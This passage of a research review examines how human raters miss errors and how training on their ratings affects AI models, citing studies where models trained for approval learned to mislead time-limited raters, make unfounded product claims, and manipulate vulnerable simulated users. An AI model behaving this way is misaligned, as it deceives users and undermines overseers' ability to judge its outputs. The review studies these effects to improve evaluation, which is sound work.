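Nearly all the mistakes in these experiments were artificial. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested real ones in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference answer in the query language SQL. They checked 600 random training examples by hand. One researcher proposed corrections and a second verified them, and together they corrected 372 (62%).

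Zhu and Kang then trained five language models on the original 600 examples and on the corrected ones. Accuracy on a separately corrected test set was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the originals. They also tried a loss correction designed for noisy rewards. It gave no consistent improvement, and for one model it did significantly worse than ordinary training on the same data.

These people made their mistakes while writing reference answers, which is a different task from rating a model's output. The result is still the best available evidence of how human mistakes affect training, because the errors had the natural mix of causes and difficulties. It doesn't involve a reward model or a choice between two answers, so it can't show how often the errors raters miss reverse a learned preference.

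In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang used a language model's own wrong answers to mathematics problems as reference answers. These mistakes were simulated, but they were ones a model is likely to make. Zhu and Kang first had to clean the set, because 16.4% of the answers that earlier work had labeled wrong were right. Training only on wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than training on correct ones. When half the answers were wrong, the loss correction still failed, even though it used the true error rate.

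The model also earned a much higher average reward for matching the wrong answers than for matching the right ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse training run was the more successful one.

Gupta and Joshi use this experiment to explain why researchers disagree about noisy labels. Studies that found little harm mostly reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that depended on the question. Loss corrections sometimes work when the mistakes follow a simple rule. In one study in the survey, a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, and a correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

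The share of wrong labels in public preference data is hard to establish. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels out of line with the rest, on five data sets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, three sets labeled by people. Some of the flagged labels may reflect differences of taste. Cleanlab will also tend not to flag labels where most raters missed the error, because those labels agree with the rest.

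### Filtering and relabeling

Checking the labels has a better record than correcting the loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for people to check preference data before training a reward model. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of reward-model benchmarks.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
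| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The raters had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and they had an AI model run any code. The same raters worked on three different sets of comparisons. Before the experiment, reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from plain human checking could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is much too large to be chance. The experiment used real human judgments, but it didn't measure how many factual errors each procedure caught. The benefit may have come partly from clearer standards.

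Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting model. Adding checked comparisons did improve on it, as did reversing the labels on comparisons that the checks had rejected and returning them to the training data. In a separate test, checking by AI models alone, without human examples to guide them, added only 0.1 points.

AI models can still help to find labels worth changing. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment on human preferences from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. The researchers reversed every label that conflicted with their reward model, which was 25% of the first set and 20% of the second. DPO on the changed labels produced larger improvements than DPO on the originals. This suggests that the changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but the evidence is indirect. If a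 reward model has learned to prefer confident wrong answers, this procedure could reverse the labels of the raters who caught the errors.

A small set of trusted labels can guard against this. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from the point that training on a large set of cheap labels gives a biased result unless those labels are perfect. Part of their method estimates the bias by comparing cheap and trusted labels on the same items. Suppose ordinary raters pick the right answer in 44% of a large set of comparisons. In a random sample of 500, they pick it 45% of the time, while careful raters with access to sources pick it 95% of the time. The corrected share is

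0.95 + (0.44 − 0.45) = 0.94.

The learned gap is then about 2.75 instead of −0.24. Unlike robust DPO, this correction can change the sign, because the trusted labels show which way the ordinary raters were wrong.

With few trusted labels, the estimate of the bias will be uncertain. Frankel and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the correction during training, accepting some bias to get a steadier result. In their experiments, this did better than earlier methods that allowed no bias. However, the cheap labels came from AI models. The researchers also treated the human labels as the truth, so the method would not correct errors that the trusted raters missed too.

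## Does training on human ratings make errors harder to see?

Training a language model against a reward model changes which errors it makes. If raters notice broken sentences but overlook wrong figures, training should remove the broken sentences and leave the wrong figures. It may add more wrong figures, since a reward model can favour an error that raters don't notice. Raters would then catch a smaller share of the trained model's errors, even if they worked as carefully as before.

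Training on human ratings could make errors harder to see even if the reward model is accurate on average. Liu and colleagues point out that training can concentrate on the kinds of answer that the reward model scores too highly. But according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing and safety training, behaviour can improve, stay the same or get worse as reward rises, so researchers have to measure what happens in each case.

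### Different errors or more convincing ones

Recall can fall because the mix of errors changes or because each error becomes more convincing. Hosking and colleagues reported early signs of the second change in 2023, when they found that training on human feedback made models' writing more assertive. This made-up example shows why the difference matters. Each column describes the errors in the same number of answers:

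| | Before training | Fewer conspicuous errors | Fewer conspicuous, more subtle errors | Same errors, more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of catching a conspicuous error | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of catching a subtle error | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Errors missed | 45 | 41 | 65 | 60 |
| Share of errors missed | 45% | 68% | 72% | 60% |

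In the second column, raters miss a much larger share of the errors, but the model makes so many fewer errors that slightly fewer get past the raters, which is better for users. In the last two columns, more errors get past the raters.

A researcher who can sort errors into types can separate the two effects. Let *w* be a type's share of all errors before training and *m* the chance that a rater misses an error of that type, with *w*′ and *m*′ for the values after training. The change in the share of errors missed is

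the sum of (*w*′ − *w*)*m* over all types + the sum of *w*′(*m*′ − *m*) over all types.

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of more convincing errors.

### Raters' mistakes before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human preferences.

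One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The other task used programming problems from the APPS collection. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

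Correctness was determined independently of these raters. For QuALITY, three to five people without a time limit had already chosen the right answer to each question. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the reading questions with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests. Passing those tests correlated with a rater's verdict (0.59) nearly as strongly as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

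A false approval is a wrong output that a rater accepts as right. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, and the share of all their verdicts that were mistaken:

| Task and reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | All mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
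| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that false approvals rose by "24.1%" and "18.3%". These are percentage points, from the first and last rows, and the relative increases were about 59% and 62%. If unsure raters count as having caught the error, recall fell from 59% to 35% on the reading task and from 70% to 52% on the programs.

The raters had not simply become more lenient. On the programs, total approvals and mistaken verdicts both rose by about 14 points while the share of correct programs hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The raters did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

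The size of the effect is uncertain because Wen and colleagues measured false approvals on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, roughly 100 per setting. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 38 points for the first increase and 5 to 32 for the last.

Using the same questions for both versions helps separate the two explanations, because the comparison excludes easy questions that the trained model may have learned to answer correctly. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong answer, so both versions chose it and only their arguments differed. The increase on that task is close to a direct measure of how convincing a wrong answer is, although the arguments may have contained different errors.

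The programming result is harder to interpret, because two wrong programs can contain different bugs. Rewarding a model for passing the easiest tests should remove the bugs that simple tests reveal. The raters also relied on simple tests, so a change in the mix of bugs could explain much of the increase.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training setup. They had planned to build on the study, but found a problem in its code for the reading task. During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether the argument was true.

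The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether this was enough text to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. For most questions, then, the model could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Reward rose during training while accuracy fell. They then gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from below 50% to above 70%.

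A further run makes the cause less clear. In it, the stories were shortened again but the other changes were kept. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain the original fall in accuracy, which disappeared with the newer model and new instructions even when the stories were shortened.

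Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their result shows that a model with enough information can learn to be right more often. After training, nearly 30% of the model's answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether raters would catch these errors more or less easily than the ones it made before training.

The programming task had similar but milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. They accept that training for human approval can reward misleading answers, but object to treating this experiment as evidence of how often that happens in standard training.

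In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately included flaws in the reward to imitate imperfect supervision. They left out the story because a person with limited time cannot check every claim against a long text. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. They also point out they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive people.

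Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper does not mention the missing text.

A reward model without access to the story resembles a rater who never opens the source. But most groups of raters catch some errors, so their choices give a reward model at least some information about accuracy. The 24-point increase is therefore good evidence of what can happen when the reward has almost no connection to the facts, but a poor estimate of what happens when raters check some of the time.

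### Facts that the rater can't see

Two studies from 2025 trained models on feedback from raters who could not see the relevant facts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot knew the products' features and the customer did not. A language model played the customers whose preferences trained the chatbot. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out something about how the purchase turned out.

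The researchers then tested both versions with 200 real people:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. The regret rate, which reflects how often buyers chose to return an item, shows how much worse the first chatbot's advice was. The human study did not include the original model from before this training, so it shows that the two kinds of feedback lead to different results, but not how much immediate feedback changed the model.

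A follow-up supplies the missing comparison, though without human raters. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, counted how often a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B told customers that a product had the feature they wanted:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
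| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training on customer satisfaction, the chatbot made far more unfounded claims. This supports the idea that optimising for approval can add errors that the person giving feedback doesn't notice. An AI judge classified the claims and the feedback was simulated, so the study doesn't measure whether each false claim became more convincing.

These errors also differ from the subtle errors in most rating work. A rater can find a wrong passenger count by opening the news report, but the customers in the shop had no document to check. The results apply best to raters who cannot check a source or never do.

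Chatbot companies also collect feedback from users, for example through thumbs-up buttons. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback. The models reliably learned to manipulate users for good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A paid rater who reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation, because nearly all of the conversations would contain none.

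Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, who treat feedback from users and feedback from paid raters as different problems. A developer can train paid raters, give them sources and check their work, but has much less control over who presses a thumbs-up button and why.

### Training on checkable answers

Errors can also become harder to find when the reward doesn't depend on human approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They could reliably judge the model's solutions from before this training, but were slower and less accurate on those from later in training. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games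 improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the highly optimised solutions.

The solutions grew longer during training and eventually became largely unintelligible, which is a different problem from a fluent paragraph with one wrong number. A contractor who can't follow a solution may reject a correct one or accept a wrong one, and the accuracy figures combine both mistakes.

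When Wen and colleagues trained their own models on correctness alone, false approvals rose much less than they had with the flawed rewards, and accuracy improved. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to say they were unsure. The study did not count "unsure" as approval, which helped keep false approvals low. On the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program was correct.

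Kirchner and colleagues also found a way to make solutions easier to check. They trained a much smaller model to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, then rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one rated highly. After several rounds, the larger model solved many more problems, and contractors judged its solutions as accurately as they had at the start. The gain in problems solved was about half that from training on correctness alone.

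In the same experiment, the larger model also trained to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately in later rounds, although the researchers warn that this pilot test had design flaws. Training against a weak checker can therefore make errors harder for people to find, at least when the model gets a reward for being wrong.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss in problem-solving by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions looked clearer and were no less accurate, but the paper leaves testing them with people to future work.

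### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures how well raters catch a current chatbot's errors before and after the chatbot is trained on paid raters' preferences. A better experiment would train two copies of one recent model. The first copy's reward model would learn from ordinary raters' choices between pairs of answers, and the second's would learn from choices between the same pairs by people who had checked every claim. Both reward models would receive the full source text, and the rest of the training would be the same.

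New raters would then judge answers from the original model and both copies without knowing which model wrote each answer. Reference labels would need to come from automatic checks or careful adjudication, even for answers that every rater had passed, because raters like those Cecil and Freedman studied would miss most of the errors. Researchers would count the errors in each answer and measure the share that raters caught, to distinguish a model that made fewer errors from one whose errors were only harder to find.

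In a second test, each version of the model would write an answer containing the same false claim, and raters would look for it. If they caught it less often in the first copy's answers than in those of the other two versions, training on ordinary ratings would have made the error more convincing. If they caught it equally often in all three, any fall in recall in the main test would have to come from a change in the mix of errors.

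The experiment would need to be fairly large. If raters catch 20% of the original model's errors, researchers would need about 200 errors from each version, with one rater judging each error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 errors from each version.

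## What happens to a test set whose labels miss errors?

If raters missed an error in a test set, a detector that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm, and a chatbot that made the error isn't penalized. Researchers can make both problems worse by discarding the items on which raters disagreed, because those are often the items where at least one rater noticed a problem.

### A good detector with a precision of 5%

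In Case A from the section on agreement, two raters each caught 20 of the 100 errors in 1,000 sections. Suppose that a researcher wants cleaner labels and keeps only the sections on which the two agreed. That removes the 32 sections that only one of them flagged and leaves 968. The researcher then tests a detector that finds 80% of all errors and wrongly flags 9 sound sections. The counts are averages:

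| Sections kept | Number | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an error, and both raters flagged it | 4 | 3.2 |
| Contain an error, and both raters passed it | 64 | 51.2 |
| Sound | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 968 | 63.4 |

Of the detector's 63.4 flags, 54.4 are right, so its real precision on these sections is about 86%. Its measured precision is about 5%, because only 3.2 of the flags match a labeled error. The same thing happened to the AI judge in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, whose measured precision fell from 90% to 2%.

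In this example the raters' catches are a random sample of the errors, which gives a simple rule:

measured precision = real precision × share of real errors that have an error label.

That share is 4 out of 68, or 5.9%. Even a perfect detector would have a measured precision of only 5.9%, and a developer trying to raise that figure would end up looking for ways to make the detector flag less. Measured recall is still correct, at 80%.

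### Models that look more accurate than they are

The same labels also greatly understate the error rate of the chatbot that wrote the sections. Its real error rate is 10%, but only 4 of the 968 sections in the reduced test set (0.4%) have an error label. Part of the gap comes from dropping the disputed sections, which lowers the real error rate of the remaining sections to 7%. The rest comes from errors the raters missed.

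If raters miss the same share of every chatbot's errors, a comparison between the chatbots is still correct. The comparison can be wrong when the chatbots make different kinds of error. Suppose raters catch 90% of conspicuous errors and 20% of subtle ones, as in the previous section's example. One chatbot makes 40 conspicuous errors in 1,000 sections, and another makes 100 subtle ones. The labels will show 36 errors for the first and 20 for the second. If training on human ratings does replace conspicuous errors with subtle ones, the change will look like progress on a test set labeled by similar raters.

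*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measures how many errors one such set of labels had missed. The researchers started from DeFacto, a collection of summaries in which raters had explained what was wrong with each inconsistent summary, meaning one that says something the source text doesn't support. They split these explanations into lists of single errors and noticed that many errors were missing. They then had a language model suggest as many further errors as it could, and the researchers themselves checked its suggestions.

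Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labeled consistent, 128 (26%) contained an inconsistency. The researchers could not decide about some of the others, and only 284 of the 500 stayed in the set as consistent. The number of errors in the whole sample of about 1,600 summaries rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, so many of the summaries that raters had already marked as faulty must have had further errors. One summary of a darts final named the title the winner had won and the loser's nationality, neither of which was in the source. The original rater had objected to the title but not the nationality.

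DeFacto's raters gave feedback for revising summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that a partial list of errors is useful for that task, since any correction improves the text, so the raters weren't careless by its standards. The missing errors become a problem when someone reuses the list as the correct labels for a test set.

The 26% also depends on a strict definition, which counts even a true statement as an inconsistency if the source does not contain it. Some raters may have noticed such additions and thought them harmless. Usually only one researcher checked each summary, after reading the model's suggestion. On 150 examples that two researchers labeled, they agreed 88% of the time (kappa 0.73). Individual labels are therefore open to dispute, but a quarter of the "consistent" summaries is too many to explain by such disputes.

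The two 2026 rechecks described earlier found the same kind of gap in other widely used test sets, one in QAGS-C and SummEval (Atasoy and colleagues) and the other in RAGTruth.

### What goes when disputed items go

In Case A every error was equally hard to find. Usually some are harder, and then dropping the disputed items changes what the test measures. Take the earlier example of 50 easy errors, which a rater catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which a rater catches 10% of the time. With two raters, the averages are:

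| | Easy errors | Hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters catch it (labeled as an error) | 32 | 0.5 |
| Only one catches it (dropped) | 16 | 9 |
| Neither catches it (labeled as sound) | 2 | 40.5 |

Nearly all the hard errors that anyone noticed are in the middle row. Once they are removed, 98% of the labeled errors are easy ones. Suppose one detector finds every easy error and no hard ones, a second finds 80% of both kinds, and neither raises any false alarms. The second finds 80 errors and the first finds 50, but the first scores higher on these labels, with a measured recall of 98% and precision of 94%, compared with 80% and 43% for the second.

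Some designers remove disputed items by policy. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), a plan for a test of aesthetic and similar judgments, requires at least three experts per item. It labels items with less than 60% agreement "ambiguous" and keeps them out of the main test. This is reasonable for matters of taste, where experts may disagree about a pair because neither option is better. But when raters disagree about a factual error, it is often because one checked and another didn't. All 32 disputed sections in Case A contain a real error, and none is ambiguous.

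The researcher could instead keep the disputed sections and label a section as an error if at least one rater flags it. In Case A this gives 36 labeled errors and raises the detector's measured precision from 5% to 32%, compared with a real precision of 90% over all 1,000 sections. But real raters also raise false alarms, and this rule labels every one of them as an error.

The effect of the rule for combining raters also depends on the scoring method. Belikova and Rykov used 154 chatbot answers in which several people had marked the false words, and scored each person's marks against everyone else's. When a mark had to match exactly, the average score was 0.29 against the words that a majority had marked and 0.07 against all the words that anyone had marked. Their own method accepts any mark that lies inside a reference mark, and it reversed the order, with 0.41 against the majority's words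 and 0.75 against anyone's. An obvious weakness of this method is that a mark on a single letter can earn full credit. But the texts and the people were the same throughout, so a score for locating errors means little without the rule for combining raters and the rule for counting a match.

### When the ranking of systems survives

Researchers often care less about a system's score than about which system is best, and bad labels can leave the ranking unchanged. In Case A, measured precision is the same fraction of real precision for every detector whose catches are unrelated to the raters' misses, so ranking these detectors by measured precision gives the same order as ranking them by real precision. The same is true of recall.

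Accuracy does not. Here are three detectors on the 968 sections of the reduced test set:

| Detector | Measured accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of errors, with 9 false alarms | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Finds 40% of errors, with 1 false alarm | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Flags nothing | 99.6% | 93.0% |

When the labels mark fewer than half of the real errors, the measured order of the detectors is exactly the reverse of the real one. A detector gains a point for each real error it finds that is labeled "error" and loses a point for each one labeled "sound", so finding more errors lowers its score.

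In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) showed how correcting labels affects a real ranking. They took 160 examples from each of four older test sets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. Each example has a text, a source and a label for whether the source supports the text. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the set. Some were false alarms. One rater had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported, although the source named Hillary Clinton as that year's Democratic nominee.

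They scored nine systems with the old and the corrected labels. The score is the chance that a system rates a supported text above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is guessing. Six of the nine were:

| System | Old labels | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, with extra training on inference | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st → 2nd |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd → 8th |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd → 1st |
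| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th → 4th |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th → 3rd |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7th → 6th |

The order of the seven general language models hardly changed. Only PaLM 2 moved, passing two models with which it was tied to two decimal places. The bigger change was that the two versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, fell relative to those seven. The researchers had trained both versions on other examples from the same four sets, with the original labels. A likely reason is that both versions had learned some of the raters' mistakes, which earned them points as long as the test contained the same mistakes.

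Wrong labels become a serious problem once systems are more accurate than the raters. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong. Two systems that are right 95% and 99% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the raters', will score 86% and 89.2%. The better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. A flawless system will score 90%. Any system that scores higher must be repeating some of the raters' mistakes, and it could score 100% only by repeating them all.

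Benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness if their labels come from ordinary raters' choices. In the earlier example of a confident answer with a subtle error, raters preferred the correct answer only 44% of the time. On a benchmark made of such pairs, a reward model that always picks the correct answer will score 44%, and one that always picks the confident, wrong answer will score 56%. A developer who trains and tests on separate parts of the raters' choices will find that the biased reward model predicts them well, and will have no reason to suspect a fault.

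### Does AI help favour the helper?

Most of these rechecks used AI models to find doubtful labels, which introduces its own bias. Nahum and colleagues combined the verdicts of four language models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) under several prompts. Two of the researchers then separately judged the examples where the combined verdict conflicted with the original label. They did this without seeing the label or the models' verdict, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

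This procedure guards well against people deferring to a model. When the models disagreed with the original label, the researchers agreed with the models only about 46% of the time, though this rose to more than two-thirds when the models' confidence was over 95%. The procedure does not guard against selection bias, because nobody rechecked examples on which the models and the original label agreed. Corrections could therefore only move labels towards the models' answers. The four models, or versions of them, were also among the nine systems in the ranking.

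A made-up example shows roughly how large this advantage is. Suppose 15% of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, a helper model is also wrong 15% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The label and the helper disagree on 255 items, and experts settle all of those correctly. On about 22 other items both are wrong, so they agree and nobody checks them. Against the corrected labels, the helper scores 87%, slightly above its real accuracy of 85%. An equally accurate model with unrelated mistakes scores 83%. Both would have scored 74.5% against the original labels.

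The new labels are therefore much better than the old ones, but they still create a difference of nearly four points between equally good models. Models that resemble the helper will share some of its advantage. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which suggests that many leading models could benefit in this way.

The size of the effect in the 2024 ranking is unknown. GPT-4o was not a helper, yet its score rose by 0.10, about as much as the helpers' scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4. The researchers also judged the conflicting examples blind, so an advantage of a few points could not explain most of the rise.

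In a rough comparison based on Cecil and Freedman's results, recall was 71% for the GPT-5 run that had helped choose the sections, 67% for fresh GPT-5 runs, and 59% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first run probably scored higher than the fresh ones because it had helped choose the sections. Gemini may have scored lower because it was worse at the task or because it was less like GPT-5, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

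Reviewers can also miss errors that the helper model misses. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted the errors that four language models had missed in the relabeled summaries, the most common type for every model was a true detail that the source did not contain. For example, a summary might name the asteroid that a spacecraft landed on when the name isn't in the source. After the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them, so it seems to have missed the original errors because the details were true. If the original raters overlooked such an error and the helper doesn't suggest it to a reviewer, the text stays in the test set labeled as error-free, and no model loses points for missing the error.

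Experts can detect this with little work by checking a random sample of the uncontested items. In the example above, 3% of the 745 uncontested labels are wrong, so experts who checked 200 would find about six wrong ones. Researchers can also leave the helpers out of the ranking, or use helpers that make different mistakes from the systems under test.

### When there is no answer key

A careful reader can establish how many passengers fell ill on a ship, but nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this second kind of judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

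To get the labels, Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The label for each of the 92 pairs of proposals is the preference of one researcher, who had to be strongly confident after the discussion and to have scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The 77% comes from comparing these labels with the scores of the two researchers who were not part of that discussion.

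Without this selection, there would have been hardly anything to predict. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Among strongly confident judgments made after a discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Because the test leaves out close calls, the 77% does not measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

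The discussions also show why a single label per pair is an unreliable standard. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another person can correct these mistakes. But more checking that day would not have settled the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

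Wrong labels explain very little of the gap between the models and the researchers if each pair has a better proposal and the researchers are equally good at spotting it and make independent mistakes. Under these assumptions, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on the test, and a model that scores 60% would really be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, however, a model with better judgment would lose points for it, and nobody could tell from the test results.

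The gap between researchers and models is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and the pairs are not independent, since one proposal can appear in up to ten of them. When Baig and colleagues excluded the four most frequent proposals, leaving 52 pairs, the estimate for researchers fell to about 70%, while Fable 5 scored 62% with its best prompt. The models did poorly partly because, when both proposals answered the same research question, they tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on only 31% of those 18 pairs when it could see the question, and on 69% of the other pairs.

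A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The models could not search the web. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so the labels may record first impressions more than considered judgments.

Baig and colleagues found that the models they tested from after Fable 5's release did no better. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, about what guessing would give. The models could be poor judges of research, or their judgments could differ from those of these ten researchers for good reasons. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures agreement.

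*TasteVal* (2026) avoids that difficulty by scoring the results of experiments instead of agreement with experts. People and AI systems decide which experiments to run, with the same limits on time and computing power and the same model to write the code. The 24 human researchers each did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading beforehand, and the best of at least two human attempts at each task became the standard. The best model still beat that standard. This does not contradict the low scores on TASTE, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between written proposals. But on a test that scores results, a model can surpass the experts even if no one agrees with its choices.

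## Which ways of rating catch more errors?

Raters find more errors when they review text that somebody has already marked, or when an AI model looks up evidence for them. If the AI also gives its verdict, they do better when the verdict is right and worse when it is wrong. In many studies, raters get bonuses for accurate work, but there is little evidence that bonuses help people catch subtle errors.

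To compare methods, we need to know how each affects recall, false alarms, cost and the independence of raters. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that a method is better, because two raters who see the same AI suggestion will tend to give the same label even if the suggestion is wrong.

### Marking smaller pieces of text

Cecil and Freedman had raters go through each medical answer section by section to encourage a more careful review. The raters still caught only about a fifth of the errors, so rating an answer in small units doesn't guarantee that people check each claim.

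Translation researchers often ask raters for more detail. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks the exact words that are wrong and gives each error a category and a severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out the category and lets the rater choose the score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compared the two schemes on translations with planted errors. Raters marked 70% of these errors under MQM and 54% under ESA. But they scored the original translation above the altered one more often under ESA (86% of the time, against 78% under MQM), because an ESA rater can lower the score without marking the error. MQM therefore seems better for finding where errors are, and ESA for ranking translations.

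Asking raters to mark the exact words that are wrong can also produce many false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization*, only 24% of crowdworkers passed two attention checks, even though they were offered a bonus for passing. Experts then examined a sample of the marks and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a fact as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source.

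### Reviewing existing marks

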